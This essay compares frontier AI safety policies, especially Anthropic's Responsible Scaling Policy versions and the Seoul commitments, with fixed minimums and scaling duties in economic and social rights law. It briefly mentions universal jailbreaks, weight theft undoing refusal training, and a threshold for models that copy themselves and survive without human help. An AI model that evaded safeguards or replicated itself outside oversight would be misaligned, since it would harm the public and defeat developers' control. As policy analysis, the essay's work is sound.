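# Fixed Minimums and Scaling Duties in Frontier AI Safety Commitments

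## What is the difference between a fixed floor and a duty that grows?

Frontier safety policies are published rules under which developers of the most capable AI models commit to assess and limit severe risks from those models, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, 2026). Many of these commitments depend on abilities that future models may or may not have. A company therefore has to decide which duties should apply to every model from the start, and which should grow as its models become more capable or as the company itself grows.

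Lawyers who work on economic and social rights have faced a similar decision since the 1960s. A treaty that promises everyone health care and schooling has to bind rich and poor states alike. Equal demands would put the poorest states in breach on the day they joined, but asking each state to do what it can would let any government use poverty as an excuse. The law came to combine two kinds of duty. A fixed floor applies in full from the start to everyone it covers, and neither a state's poverty nor, in the AI case, a model's modest abilities reduces it. A scaling duty grows with some variable, which for states is the resources they have. Whether this split could also organize AI companies' safety policies depends on how the legal version works in detail.

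### Article 2(1) of the Covenant

Under Article 2(1) of the United Nations' *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (1966), each state that joins undertakes "to take steps", alone and through international cooperation, "to the maximum of its available resources", and "with a view to achieving progressively the full realization of the rights" in the Covenant. The steps may take any appropriate form, but legislation is the only one the article names. The Covenant, which took effect on 3 January 1976, covers rights to work, social security, food, housing, health, education and cultural life.

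The word "progressively" allows a state time, and the reference to available resources means that what it must do in any year depends on the resources it can draw on. The goal can be far off. Article 12, for example, says everyone has a right to "the highest attainable standard of physical and mental health", which no government can achieve in one budget.

The drafters could write a stricter rule when they wanted to, as they did for primary education. Article 13 requires primary education to be compulsory and free to all, but allows free secondary and higher education to come by "progressive introduction". Under Article 14, a state that joins without free primary schooling must adopt a detailed plan within two years, and the plan must set the number of years the state will take to provide it. For health and housing, the text does not distinguish what a state owes now from what it owes eventually.

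### How the Committee drew the line

The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights' *General comment No. 3* (1990) supplied one. The Committee is the body of experts that examines the progress reports states must file, and a general comment is its interpretation of the treaty, which is influential but not part of the treaty. To follow its reasoning, suppose that one state can afford 50 dollars of health spending per person each year and another can afford 5,000, and that both have villages without a clinic.

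Both states have some duties that apply immediately. They must guarantee the rights without discrimination, so neither may open clinics only where one ethnic or religious group lives. They must also start acting on the rights. The Committee pointed out that the promise "to take steps" is unqualified, and concluded that a state must take "deliberate, concrete and targeted" steps within a reasonably short time after the Covenant takes effect for it. The poor state therefore cannot postpone its first rural health program until its economy has grown. It may choose between traveling nurses and permanent clinics, but it should explain the choice to the Committee, which makes the final decision on whether the means were appropriate.

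After that the amounts diverge. Progressive realization is the duty to move toward full enjoyment of a right over time, as resources allow. The Committee called it "a necessary flexibility device" but limited that flexibility by requiring states to move "as expeditiously and effectively as possible". For the rich state, this may well mean providing specialist hospitals and mental health services, and its government would be failing if it offered only vaccinations and midwives. In the poor state, those two services might be all that the duty requires this year, but the Committee can expect more if the state's revenue doubles.

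The Committee read "available resources" to include what a state can obtain from other countries, and it described cooperation for development as an obligation of all states, particularly those in a position to help. A poor government that turned down a fully funded vaccination program could hardly claim that it lacked the means.

A duty to advance would achieve little if governments could freely reverse their progress. A retrogressive measure is a deliberate step that lowers protection already given, such as closing a third of the rich state's rural clinics to pay for a tax cut. The Committee allowed such measures only after "the most careful consideration" and with a full justification that takes into account all the rights in the Covenant and the full use of available resources. Lawyers have since developed this requirement into more detailed tests. Because a state is judged partly against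 the protection it has already given, the rich state can be in breach at a level of care that would be a major achievement in the poor one.

Paragraph 10 of the comment addresses how little is too little. Drawing on more than a decade of state reports, the Committee concluded that every state has a minimum core obligation to secure at least the essential level of each right. A state in which "any significant number of individuals" lacks essential primary health care is, on the face of it, in breach. The Committee reasoned that without such a minimum, the Covenant would lose most of its reason for existing. So the missing clinics count against both governments, and the one with 50 dollars per person has to put basic care in the villages ahead of a heart surgery unit in the capital.

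A state may blame a lack of resources for failing to meet the minimum core if it can show that it made every effort to use everything at its disposal to meet that minimum first. The state bears the burden of proof, so merely asserting that money is short is not enough. Still, a government that is poor enough and diligent enough can fall below the minimum core without breaching the treaty, so the minimum core is not strictly a fixed floor. Courts and scholars disagree about whether it should be called a floor at all, among other points.

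Some of the cheaper duties apply however poor the state is. Under paragraph 11, a state that demonstrably cannot pay must still strive for the widest possible enjoyment of the right, monitor how far people go without it, and devise strategies and programs to improve matters. Paragraph 12 adds low-cost programs for vulnerable people, even in a severe recession. A state too poor to staff a clinic in every village can still count the villages that lack one. Monitoring is arguably the most solid floor in the scheme because it costs little and the other duties depend on it. Without the count, nobody can tell whether the state is making progress or whether it is as poor as it claims.

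Applying the Covenant's structure to AI companies is an analogy, because the Covenant places its duties on states and does not bind companies. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights explained in General Comment No. 24 that it deals with business conduct only indirectly.

### Frontier developers and their policies

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level of the day. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "frontier AI" to mean particularly capable AI that matches or exceeds today's most advanced systems. By that standard, an unchanged model can drop out of the category because rivals have built better ones, even though it is no less dangerous than before. Laws that regulate frontier developers use their own definitions.

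The research nonprofit METR introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve that companies had published by December 2025. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. The dangers they cover most often are biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research.

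All twelve policies include safeguards for deployment, which is the release of a model for use, and some arrangement for accountability. Eleven cover the security of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model and that a thief could copy. METR found conditions for holding back a release in only nine policies and for halting development in only eight. Nine policies set capability thresholds, which are defined levels of model ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards. The policies of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA lack these thresholds, which are the mechanism the other nine rely on most.

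### How an if-then rule works

That device is a conditional promise that if a model can do X, the developer will have safeguard Y in place. A safeguard here is any measure that lowers risk, such as securing the weights, training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its use, or limiting access.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop if-then commitments in 2023 and later led the drafting of Anthropic's 2026 policy, worked through an example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Few people know how to make a chemical or biological weapon, and he started from the threat that an AI model might stand in for the expert adviser an attacker lacks. From this he derived a "tripwire", his word for a capability threshold, which a model reaches when it can advise a malicious person well enough to give that person a substantial chance of producing and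 releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

Once a model has this ability, the developer may offer it only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to extract the advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to get the weights. Storage must be secure because anyone who holds the weights may be able to undo the model's training to refuse. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not deploy or even keep the model until it can. In practice, that probably means pausing development when a model comes near the tripwire.

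Knowing when a model is near the threshold is the hard part. In the ideal experiment, people without expertise would try to build the weapon, some of them with the model's help, and evaluators would compare how many succeeded with and without it, but nobody can run this experiment. Evaluators can have volunteers attempt the hardest laboratory steps with a harmless substitute, but this is slow and expensive, and they more often ask the model questions about chemistry and biology. These questions are deliberately easier than the real task. A model that does badly on them would probably be a poor weapons adviser, but a good score is only weak evidence that it would be a useful one. Karnofsky therefore suggested a buffer, so that the safeguards take effect when tests suggest the threshold is close.

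Models have since reached a level of capability where the tests settle very little. Anthropic (2026) reported that its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, while slower evidence, including an extensive laboratory trial, has not shown clearly that the risk is high. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway, beginning in May 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that several other developers did much the same that year because they could not rule out that their models had crossed a threshold. The rule they applied was looser than the written one and closer to "if we cannot show that the model lacks X".

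The if-then form is appealing partly because people can accept it without agreeing about the future. Someone who expects dangerous abilities next year thinks the rule will soon bring strong safeguards, while someone who expects them never to arrive thinks it will require little beyond testing. Developers have to test in either case, because otherwise they would never learn that the "if" had come true. The conditional rule therefore depends on an unconditional duty to test, much as the Covenant's growing duties depend on the duty to monitor. Not every company has accepted even that duty. METR notes that Magic, a developer of coding models, put off its full set of tests for dangerous capabilities until its models exceed 50 percent on a public programming benchmark.

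### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024 governments helped turn this pattern into a joint commitment. On the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, Britain and South Korea announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The companies listed in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Zhipu.ai in China and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. Four more companies joined later.

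The commitments are voluntary and have eight numbered paragraphs, archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and to assess the risks of its frontier models throughout their life, including before deployment. Each also promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, explain how it chose them, and state what it would do if a model reached one. The companies promised to be open about all this, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a disproportionate degree.

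The companies' strongest promise, in paragraph IV, is "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards cannot keep the risks below the thresholds.

On its face this is a fixed floor, and a stricter one than the minimum core. It makes no exception for a company that is short of money or behind its rivals, whereas the minimum core allows a poor state to plead lack of resources. The difference is sensible because lack of means is a reasonable excuse for failing to provide something, but a much weaker one for going ahead with something dangerous. A state without money cannot meet a duty to provide clinics, while a developer that cannot afford the safeguards can always comply by not building the model.

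The trouble is that each company sets its own floor. It chooses its thresholds with input from "trusted actors", which may include its home government, and may define them by model capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model. It may also change its approach later if it publicly explains why. The Seoul text creates no equivalent of the Covenant's Committee, which has the last word on whether a state has done enough. A company could technically keep its promise by choosing a threshold it never expects to reach. Some signatories had not yet chosen thresholds. According to the late 2025 list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had published no framework.

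### Model capability and developer capacity

A state's duties under the Covenant grow with its own capacity, whereas a developer's duties under an if-then rule grow with model capability, meaning what the model can do, including the harm it could enable. The developer's duties depend little on developer capacity, meaning the money, staff, computing power and expertise the company could spend on safety.

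Suppose a start-up with thirty employees has a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen, while the best model of a company with billions in revenue could not. Under an if-then rule, the start-up owes the full set of safeguards and the large company owes little beyond testing. Under the Covenant's logic, duties depend on resources, so the start-up owes what thirty people can manage and the large company owes far more. Either rule alone would be hard to defend. The start-up's model is dangerous in an attacker's hands however small the developer is, so relaxing the safeguards would leave it unguarded. Yet a rule that looks only at the model asks almost nothing of the company best placed to pay for safety research. Training the most capable models takes a great deal of money, so capability and resources often rise together, which makes it easy to overlook that a policy has left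 one of them out.

The two duties also grow for different purposes. A state spends more on clinics to bring its people closer to the full enjoyment of a right, while a developer adds safeguards for a more dangerous model to keep the risk below the same threshold as before. The developer may spend ten times as much on security as it did last year and leave the public no safer, if the model has become that much more attractive to steal.

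A few commitments and proposals touch on developer capacity. The Seoul signatories promised to "continually invest" in their ability to manage risk and to assign "sufficient resources", but the text gives no amount and no link to a company's size. Williams and Freund proposed a firmer commitment for Anthropic, with a minimum level of staffing or investment for its published safety goals. A set number of staff would be a fixed floor, while a set share of revenue would be a scaling duty of the kind the Covenant's drafters had in mind, because the amount would depend on the developer's means.

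The choice of variable matters most when a model needs safeguards that its developer can't provide. Anthropic found its 2025 safeguards affordable, but warned that a single company might be unable to put in place those needed for more capable models. It cited a report by the research organization RAND, which judged that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. The Covenant gives a state whose duty exceeds its means more time and a claim on help from others. A strict if-then rule requires a developer in that position to stop and wait. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to do so.

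## Have fixed floors worked in economic and social rights law?

Economic and social rights law has long had similar trouble with its fixed floor, the minimum core, because some states that owe it cannot afford it. The UN Committee has taken two different positions on whether poverty excuses these states. Scholars disagree about what the core contains, and South Africa's Constitutional Court, which decided the best-known cases, has declined to define it every time it was asked. Fixed minimums have still worked in some places, mostly where a legislature or minister had already defined them in terms a court could check.

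### Can a state plead poverty?

General Comment No. 3 excuses a state that can prove it gave the minimum core priority but still lacked the resources to meet it. Ten years later, the Committee withdrew that excuse for the right to health. It wrote in paragraph 47 of General Comment No. 14 (2000) that a state "cannot, under any circumstances whatsoever, justify its non-compliance" with core obligations. It called these obligations non-derogable, meaning that a state may not suspend them even in an emergency.

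The Maastricht Guidelines, which a group of experts drew up in 1997, contributed to this change, according to *Conceptualising minimum core obligations under the right to health* (Forman, Caraoshi and colleagues, 2016). The experts wrote that core obligations apply "irrespective of the availability of resources of the country concerned", and presented this as the Committee's own doctrine. They misread the Committee, which had written in General Comment No. 3 (1990) that any assessment of the core "must also take account of resource constraints". Their narrower claim that scarcity leaves some minimum duties in place was better supported, since even General Comment No. 3 requires a state with no money to monitor and plan.

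Suppose the state in the earlier example, which can afford 50 dollars of health spending per person, would need 70 to provide basic care in every village. Under the 1990 rule, its government can avoid a finding of breach by using its accounts to show that it spent nothing on prestige hospitals. Under the 2000 rule, it is in breach this year and next year whatever it does. An equally poor neighbor that spent half its health budget on a presidential clinic is also in breach, so a monitor who applies the 2000 rule strictly cannot distinguish between the two governments.

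The Committee answered that other states "in a position to assist" must help, so they are partly responsible for the shortfall. Not all governments have accepted this. The legal scholar Katharine Young (2008) notes in *The Minimum Core of Economic and Social Rights* that the United States in particular has disputed that these cross-border duties are legal and not just moral.

The Committee also changed the core from a set of results to a set of obligations. In 1990 the core had included essential primary health care that actually reaches people. In 2000 the Committee listed access to health services without discrimination, minimum food, basic shelter, water and sanitation, the essential drugs on the World Health Organization's list, a fair distribution of facilities, and a national health strategy. It put vaccination and care for mothers and children in a second list of duties "of comparable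 priority". Some of these duties cost little. Any government can stop turning ethnic minorities away from clinics, and most can write a plan. However, Young cites a scholar who thought that few states could supply all the essential drugs. "Non-derogable" makes sense for the ban on discrimination, but it is hard to see what it could mean for a medicine that a country cannot buy.

### Where would the content come from?

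An absolute core needs definite content, and Young doubts that anyone can supply it. She says advocates have looked for it in the moral essence of each right, in what states already agree on, and in the obligations that some institution could enforce. She thinks each method has something to offer but none yields a fixed minimum.

People who look for the essence of a right work backward to the interest that justifies it. David Bilchitz, a South African legal scholar, bases the right to housing on the need for shelter, which protects people from the elements and so helps them survive. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who was not writing about the minimum core, started from freedom. He argued that people who have no private place to sleep or wash, and are forbidden to do so in public, are not free to do either at all. Both arguments support a right to housing, but they suggest different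 minimums, since a tent might satisfy the first but not the second.

Survival is a less exact standard than it looks. Young cites the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people have stayed alive on very little food and that life expectancy keeps rising as diets improve, so any "minimum nutrition" line is partly arbitrary. Survival also doesn't settle what a health service owes to a patient who is dying anyway. Human dignity handles that case better, but a core based on dignity would vary between societies, because the goods a person needs to appear in public without shame also vary, as Sen pointed out.

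In its early years, the Committee relied on consensus, distilling the core from the reports that states filed. This suited a body that could not yet hear complaints, because governments find it harder to reject a standard drawn from their own practice. But what more than 150 states agree on tends to be thin and vague. Young also asks whether the agreement that counts should be that of governments, judges, or specialists in health and housing. Requiring unanimity lets a single state block the standard, while accepting a majority removes the protection that rights are supposed to give minorities. Agreement can also harm the poor, as when lenders and many governments converged in the 1990s on economic reforms that cut social entitlements. Young observes that the Committee moved away from state practice in the same decade.

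The Committee moved toward lists of obligations like the one for health. Young finds little logic in how these lists differ. For the right to work, the Committee's core mainly concerned discrimination and had little in common with the bans on forced labor and child labor that other treaties treat as fundamental. She suspects that the Committee was partly trying to establish its own area of work and stay out of the International Labour Organization's. Judges who decide what belongs in the core have their own reason to keep it small, since it is much easier to order a government to stop an eviction than to order it to build houses.

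Her deeper objection to the lists is that the duties depend on one another. If landlords and officials leave tenants alone, the state has little protecting to do, but it must provide more policing and emergency housing as they evict more people. A list that fixes one of these duties as core and excludes another will be wrong as soon as conditions change.

Young would stop looking for a core and instead supervise what states provide through indicators, which are statistics tracked over time, and benchmarks, which are targets for a particular country and period. The Committee already discusses such targets with each state and checks progress against them when the state next reports. Where a government's own conduct takes something away, as in a forced eviction, a court needs no theory of the core to ask whether the government caused the loss.

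For cases in which a state limits a right, Young favors balancing. She takes from the German legal theorist Robert Alexy the principle that the worse the harm to one interest, the more important the competing interest must be. Her example is Mr. Soobramoney, a 41-year-old South African with chronic kidney failure whose other illnesses ruled out a transplant. A public hospital refused him dialysis, and he asked the Constitutional Court to order the hospital to provide it. The court sided with the hospital because of the cost. Young follows another scholar, Karin Lehmann, in arguing that a line between core and periphery cannot explain this result, because Mr. Soobramoney needed dialysis as much as the patients who got it and was refused because of the cost to everyone else.

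That is a good argument against an absolute core of medical treatment. It is weaker against a core of clean water or vaccines, where providing for one person does not mean letting another die. Her alternative also depends heavily on the goodwill of the state, which helps set the target. Brigit Toebes, one of the scholars whose work Forman and colleagues review, doubted that governments would choose demanding thresholds and hold themselves to them. Young herself warns that indicators can carry a "veneer of objectivity", and wants the people affected to help set them. The mostly admiring *Commentary on Katharine G. Young's article*, on the law blog Opinio Juris, found her proposal "a little nebulous at times".

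### Mali and Canada

Young asks whether the minimum core is the same in Mali as in Canada. The scholars she cites disagree. Asbjørn Eide thought that countries with more resources have a higher core from the start. Fons Coomans replied that a core that varies by country would undermine the idea that human rights are universal. Craig Scott and former Committee chair Philip Alston proposed both an absolute core for all states and a relative core for each state, so that Mali might owe no more than the absolute core while Canada would owe considerably more.

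Eide's version has no fixed floor, because a minimum that rises with national income is a scaling duty, even if a state owes all of it today. A single core for Mali and Canada avoids this, but it has to be low enough for Mali to meet, and at that level it would require very little of the Canadian government. Critics have long complained that the doctrine directs attention only to poor states. The Committee answered, correctly, that some people in the richest countries also live below the core, and a monitor who counted only national averages would miss them. For most Canadians, though, any protection the Covenant adds has to come from the scaling duty.

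### Three cases in South Africa

South Africa's 1996 constitution gives everyone a right of access to housing, health care, food, water and social security. It requires the state to take "reasonable legislative and other measures, within its available resources" to realize those rights progressively. The wording comes largely from the Covenant, and human rights groups soon asked the Constitutional Court to adopt the minimum core as well.

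The first chance to apply a fixed floor came in *Government of the Republic of South Africa v Grootboom*. Yacoob's (2000) judgment describes how Irene Grootboom lived outside Cape Town in a shack settlement without water, sewage or refuse collection, where some of her neighbors had waited seven years for subsidized housing. In September 1998 residents began moving onto vacant private land that the authorities had earmarked for low-cost homes. The owner obtained an eviction order, and in May 1999 the evictors bulldozed and burned the residents' shacks, a day early and at the municipality's expense. The families camped on a sports field under plastic sheeting as the winter rains began.

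A lower court rejected a core right to shelter for everyone. It relied on a separate clause about children and ordered the state to shelter the children and their parents, with tents, portable latrines and a regular water supply as the provisional bare minimum. When the government appealed, South Africa's Human Rights Commission and a university law center argued that all the families, including adults without children, were entitled to a minimum core of shelter under General Comment No. 3.

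Yacoob gave several reasons for not defining a minimum core. The Committee had never specified what the core of housing was. It had developed its idea over years of reading state reports, and the court had no comparable information. People's needs also differ between the city and the countryside, and from person to person, since some lack only land, others need land and a house, and others could build for themselves if they could borrow. He added that the constitutional test is whether the state's measures are reasonable. But he allowed that, in a case with enough information, a court might consider a minimum core when deciding what is reasonable.

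Under the test he adopted, a court asks whether the program is coherent, whether each level of government has clear tasks and the money and staff to do them, and whether officials are carrying it out. The court does not ask whether the government could have found a better policy or spent its money more wisely. A program fails if it leaves out a significant part of society, and it may fail if it improves the national statistics but does nothing for the people in most desperate need. South Africa's housing program failed for the latter reason, because it was building permanent homes at scale but had made no reasonable provision for people who had nowhere to live in the meantime.

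The ruling did more for housing policy than for the families who had sued. It gave them a right to a reasonable program, but not to any specific benefit under it. According to ESCR-Net's *Government of the Republic of South Africa & Ors v Grootboom*, most municipalities created a "Grootboom allocation" in their budgets for people in desperate need, but the results for the community were disappointing, and it took further legal action to enforce the remedy. At the hearing, the government had offered the families temporary help, but four months later they were back in court because it had not kept its promise.

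In 2002 the court heard *Minister of Health v Treatment Action Campaign*. A single dose of the drug nevirapine could reduce the risk that a mother with HIV would infect her baby at birth. The manufacturer had offered to supply it free for five years, but the government allowed it at only two public research sites in each province. Campaigners sued and again argued for a minimum core. The judges answered that no government could provide even a basic service to the whole population at once, and that the state could only be expected to act reasonably. They found the restriction unreasonable and ordered the government to lift it.

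A minimum core could hardly have gained the campaigners more in that case. The drug cost the state nothing, doctors at other public hospitals were ready to use it, and the government was preventing them. The court's remark about impossibility is right about services that need money and staff everywhere at once, but it does not apply to a duty not to obstruct. Young reports that counsel for the health minister nonetheless considered the reasonableness standard a "partial victory", because it would constrain the government less than a core would.

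In the third dispute, *Mazibuko v City of Johannesburg* (O'Regan, 2009), five residents of Phiri, a poor part of Soweto, challenged the amount of free water the city provided. The city gave every account holder 6 kilolitres a month. In Phiri it had replaced a flat-rate supply, much of which leaked away or went unpaid for, with prepaid meters that shut off when the free water ran out. A national regulation of 2001 already defined a basic supply as 25 litres per person per day or 6 kilolitres per household per month. The water had to be available within 200 metres of the home, at a rate of at least 10 litres a minute, with no household cut off for more than seven full days a year.

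In a crowded home, the monthly allowance in that regulation can provide less than its daily amount per person. Six kilolitres a month is about 200 litres a day, enough to give eight people 25 litres each. Twenty people lived on the plot that belonged to Lindiwe Mazibuko's mother, and if they shared one allowance, each would have had about 10 litres a day.

The High Court ordered 50 litres per person per day. The Supreme Court of Appeal reduced this to 42, the amount it thought a dignified life required. The Constitutional Court set both orders aside and found the city's policy reasonable and the meters lawful. O'Regan reasoned that what counts as sufficient water depends on circumstances and changes over time, and that the government is better placed than a court to investigate this and answers to voters for the result. She saw the court's job as making the government explain and justify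 its choice. The Constitutional Court also rejected the argument that prepaid meters were a retrogressive measure, a decision that dismayed rights activists, according to ESCR-Net's *Lindiwe Mazibuko & Others v City of Johannesburg & Others*.

Figures of 25, 42 and 50 litres were all under consideration, so O'Regan had reason to doubt that judges could find the correct one by reading the constitution. Her restraint disadvantaged large households, because a policy can be reasonable for a city of three million people and still leave a crowded plot with less than half of the regulation's amount per person.

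Reasonableness is now also a standard under the Covenant itself. Since 2013, an Optional Protocol has allowed people to bring complaints to the Committee against states that accept the Protocol. Article 8(4) requires the Committee to consider whether the steps a state took were reasonable.

### The case for keeping a core

Bilchitz has been the most persistent critic of the South African approach. In *Poverty and Fundamental Rights* (2007) he argued that survival comes first because people need to be alive to value anything else, and that this thin standard suits a society whose members disagree about what makes a good life. As Forman and colleagues describe it, his answer to the problem of numbers is for courts to state the general principle and governments to turn it into practical minimum standards, taking account of costs and capacity. Governments would also set plans, targets and deadlines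 so that others could measure their progress.

On this approach, the judges in *Mazibuko* could have held that the right covers at least enough water for drinking and basic hygiene, and required the city to show that 10 litres provides it, without having to choose between 42 and 50 litres. This deals with much of O'Regan's worry about judges setting quantities. Bilchitz accepts that the approach works less well for medicine, because what a patient needs to survive may cost more than any health service can pay. For health care he proposes a pragmatic minimum that takes treatment costs and other social needs into account. Mr. Soobramoney would probably have lost under that rule too.

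In *Minimum Core Obligations* (2017), the philosopher John Tasioulas defined the minimum core more narrowly, as the obligations that every state must meet immediately and in full, and left the others to progressive realization. Much of the earlier confusion came from using the term at once for the most important part of a right, the part that no emergency can suspend, and the part that a judge can enforce. These need not be the same. For example, curing a fatal disease matters more than accurately reporting how many people have it, but a poor state can file the report this year even if it cannot yet provide the cure.

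Audrey Chapman and Sage Russell had already moved toward this approach when they asked what a state must do as soon as it joins the Covenant. Chapman preferred duties of conduct, such as adopting a plan or ending discrimination, to duties of result. Most countries lacked the data to show whether they had achieved a result, and no single list of measures would achieve it everywhere.

Defining the core by timing clearly answers Young's question about Mali and Canada. Both states owe the same core, and anything more that Canada owes falls under the duty that grows. But if every state owes the core at once, it can contain only what the poorest can manage with whatever help they can get. Chapman and Russell warned that governments might treat such a low floor as a ceiling. A court or committee that adopts this definition therefore has to take the growing duty just as seriously, or a rich state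 will be able to satisfy the law by doing almost nothing.

### A minimum that a court enforced

German courts enforce a social minimum, which South Africa's courts declined to do, even though Germany's constitution has no list of social rights. They derive it mainly from the constitution's clause on human dignity. Young traces the minimum core partly to a different article, which forbids any encroachment on the "essential content" of a basic right, but that article has played little part in German case law.

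In February 2010 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on Hartz IV welfare payments, which had started in 2005 at 345 euros a month for a single adult. The judges held that everyone in need has a right to the means for physical existence and for a minimum of social, cultural and political life. Parliament must always meet this minimum, but it has some latitude in setting the amount. The judges struck down the rates because of how officials had calculated them, though they did not find that 345 euros was plainly too little. Officials had taken a survey of what poor households spend and made deductions from it without evidence. They had also set the payment for a young child at 60 percent of an adult's without studying what children need, and had left out costs such as school supplies.

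The court gave parliament until the end of the year to recalculate the payments. The new adult rate was 364 euros, up only slightly from 359. The same method had more effect two years later, in a case about asylum seekers. Their payments had not changed since 1993, although prices had risen. This time the court found the sum plainly insufficient and ordered higher payments until parliament passed a new law.

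Germany is rich, had run a national benefits system for decades, and collected detailed figures on household spending. Yacoob had none of that for housing in the Western Cape. The German judges were also less worried than O'Regan about choosing a number, because in 2010 they left that choice to parliament. They required parliament to explain how it calculated the amount and kept the power to intervene if the amount was indefensible. Courts in Colombia, a poorer country, have also enforced minimums. Forman and colleagues note that judges there have based important health rulings on the *mínimo vital*, a set of minimum conditions for a dignified life.

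### When a court or monitor can apply a floor

These cases suggest that a floor should be defined before anyone sues over it, in terms an outsider can measure. "Essential primary health care" is too vague for that, but most of South Africa's water regulation can be checked by measuring distances and volumes. With it, the city could tell that about 100,000 of its households had no tap within 200 metres. A precise rule also needs the right unit. The Phiri case might have gone differently if the minister had set the minimum only per person, without the per-household alternative.

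Courts also need evidence to apply a minimum core. Richard Goldstone, who sat on South Africa's Constitutional Court, later said that its decisions left the subject open and challenged lawyers to bring more evidence about the minimum core. He wanted filings that set out social and economic data alongside the legal argument. A poor claimant can seldom produce such data, which is a reason to put the burden of proof on the state. Sandra Liebenberg, a South African scholar, values the core mainly because it shifts that burden. Once a claimant shows that she is below the core, the government has to prove that it did what it could. Under a plain reasonableness test, she may have to show what is wrong with a national program without having seen its budget.

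Whether a state can plead lack of money should depend on the kind of duty. A ban on discrimination, a duty not to block a free drug, and a duty to count the people without water can all be absolute, because lack of money is rarely a good reason for failing at them. But some governments can't afford to provide clinics and houses. For those duties, General Comment No. 3, which lets a state plead lack of resources if it can prove it, works better than General Comment No. 14, which allows no excuse. An absolute rule that the poorest states cannot obey will either put them in permanent breach or push the Committee to weaken the rule until they can comply.

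Finally, a finding of breach needs a consequence. Young discusses constitutional scholar Mark Tushnet's suggestion that courts could combine a strong right with a mild remedy, holding firmly to the standard while letting the government choose how to meet it. That can work if the order sets a deadline. The families in *Grootboom* won a ruling about the national program but had to go back to court for what they were owed. Germany's constitutional court gave parliament a deadline in 2010, and in 2012 it also set an interim sum that the state had to pay until a new law was in place.

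## What is fixed and what grows in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy?

Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023. The first four required the company to hold back a model that it could not make safe enough. The five since February 2026 contain no such general duty, and their firmest promises are about what Anthropic will report and which existing protections it will keep. The latest, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July 2026. In mid-November, the most recent entry on the company's policy page was a risk report from August, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026).

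### Safety levels and the duty to stop

The 2023 policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and required stronger protections at higher levels. Anthropic based the levels loosely on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. It classified its models at the time as ASL-2 and reserved ASL-3 for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. It also promised to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below, so that the tests would be ready before any model reached the higher level.

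The duty to stop was part of the policy from the beginning. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version to include it, describes a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risks "below acceptable levels". If tests on a half-trained model had suggested it could soon guide a novice through making a pathogen, and the security team had needed six more months, Anthropic would have had to delay the model until then.

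This clause combined a fixed minimum, the limit on acceptable risk, with protections that grew with the model. Anthropic later described the commitment as applying whether or not other developers did the same. But as under the Seoul commitments, the company set its own minimum, because it decided what "acceptable" meant.

### From numbers to outcomes

Anthropic fell short of some of the first policy's exact requirements. It had to complete a full round of tests every three months, and it finished one round three days late. Its tests also needed a sixfold buffer, to give warning before a model with six times the effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms) could cross a threshold. In one area, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish that buffer. It disclosed these lapses in October 2024 and judged that they had posed minimal risk. Version 2.0, published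 the same day, extended the interval to six months and dropped the sixfold figure.

Version 2.0 also replaced many specific instructions with required outcomes. For example, the first policy required Anthropic to use 1 percent of a model's computing budget to draw out its abilities during testing, while version 2.0 required it to match the effort it expected from a real attacker. The new standard is a better aim, since 1 percent might be too little for one model and wasteful for another, but it is harder to check. An outsider with access to the accounts could verify the 1 percent, whereas people could disagree about how hard an attacker would try. Like the 1 percent rule, South Africa's water regulation was easy to check even if its numbers were not quite right.

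In this revision, Anthropic kept the duty to stop but removed its commitment to guard ASL-2 models against distillation, in which someone trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one. It reasoned that models at that level were not yet dangerous enough to need this protection. A model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help had automatically led to stricter safeguards under the 2023 policy, but in version 2.0 it led only to more testing and faster preparation.

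Version 2.1 (March 2025) added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately funded state weapons program. In the same revision, Anthropic withdrew its promise to define the next level's tests in advance. It argued that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels, so it would instead reconsider all its thresholds each time it upgraded its safeguards. The argument about levels is fair, but the change replaced a deadline that came before the dangerous model with a review that is due only after an upgrade.

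### ASL-3 takes effect

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote to narrow the range of thieves that its ASL-3 security had to stop. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and anyone a state had compromised. Anthropic explained that ASL-3 was mainly meant to keep large numbers of people from using an unguarded model to make weapons, and that these people were more likely to gain access through a universal jailbreak, a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards across many requests, than through theft by one of the few employees capable of it.

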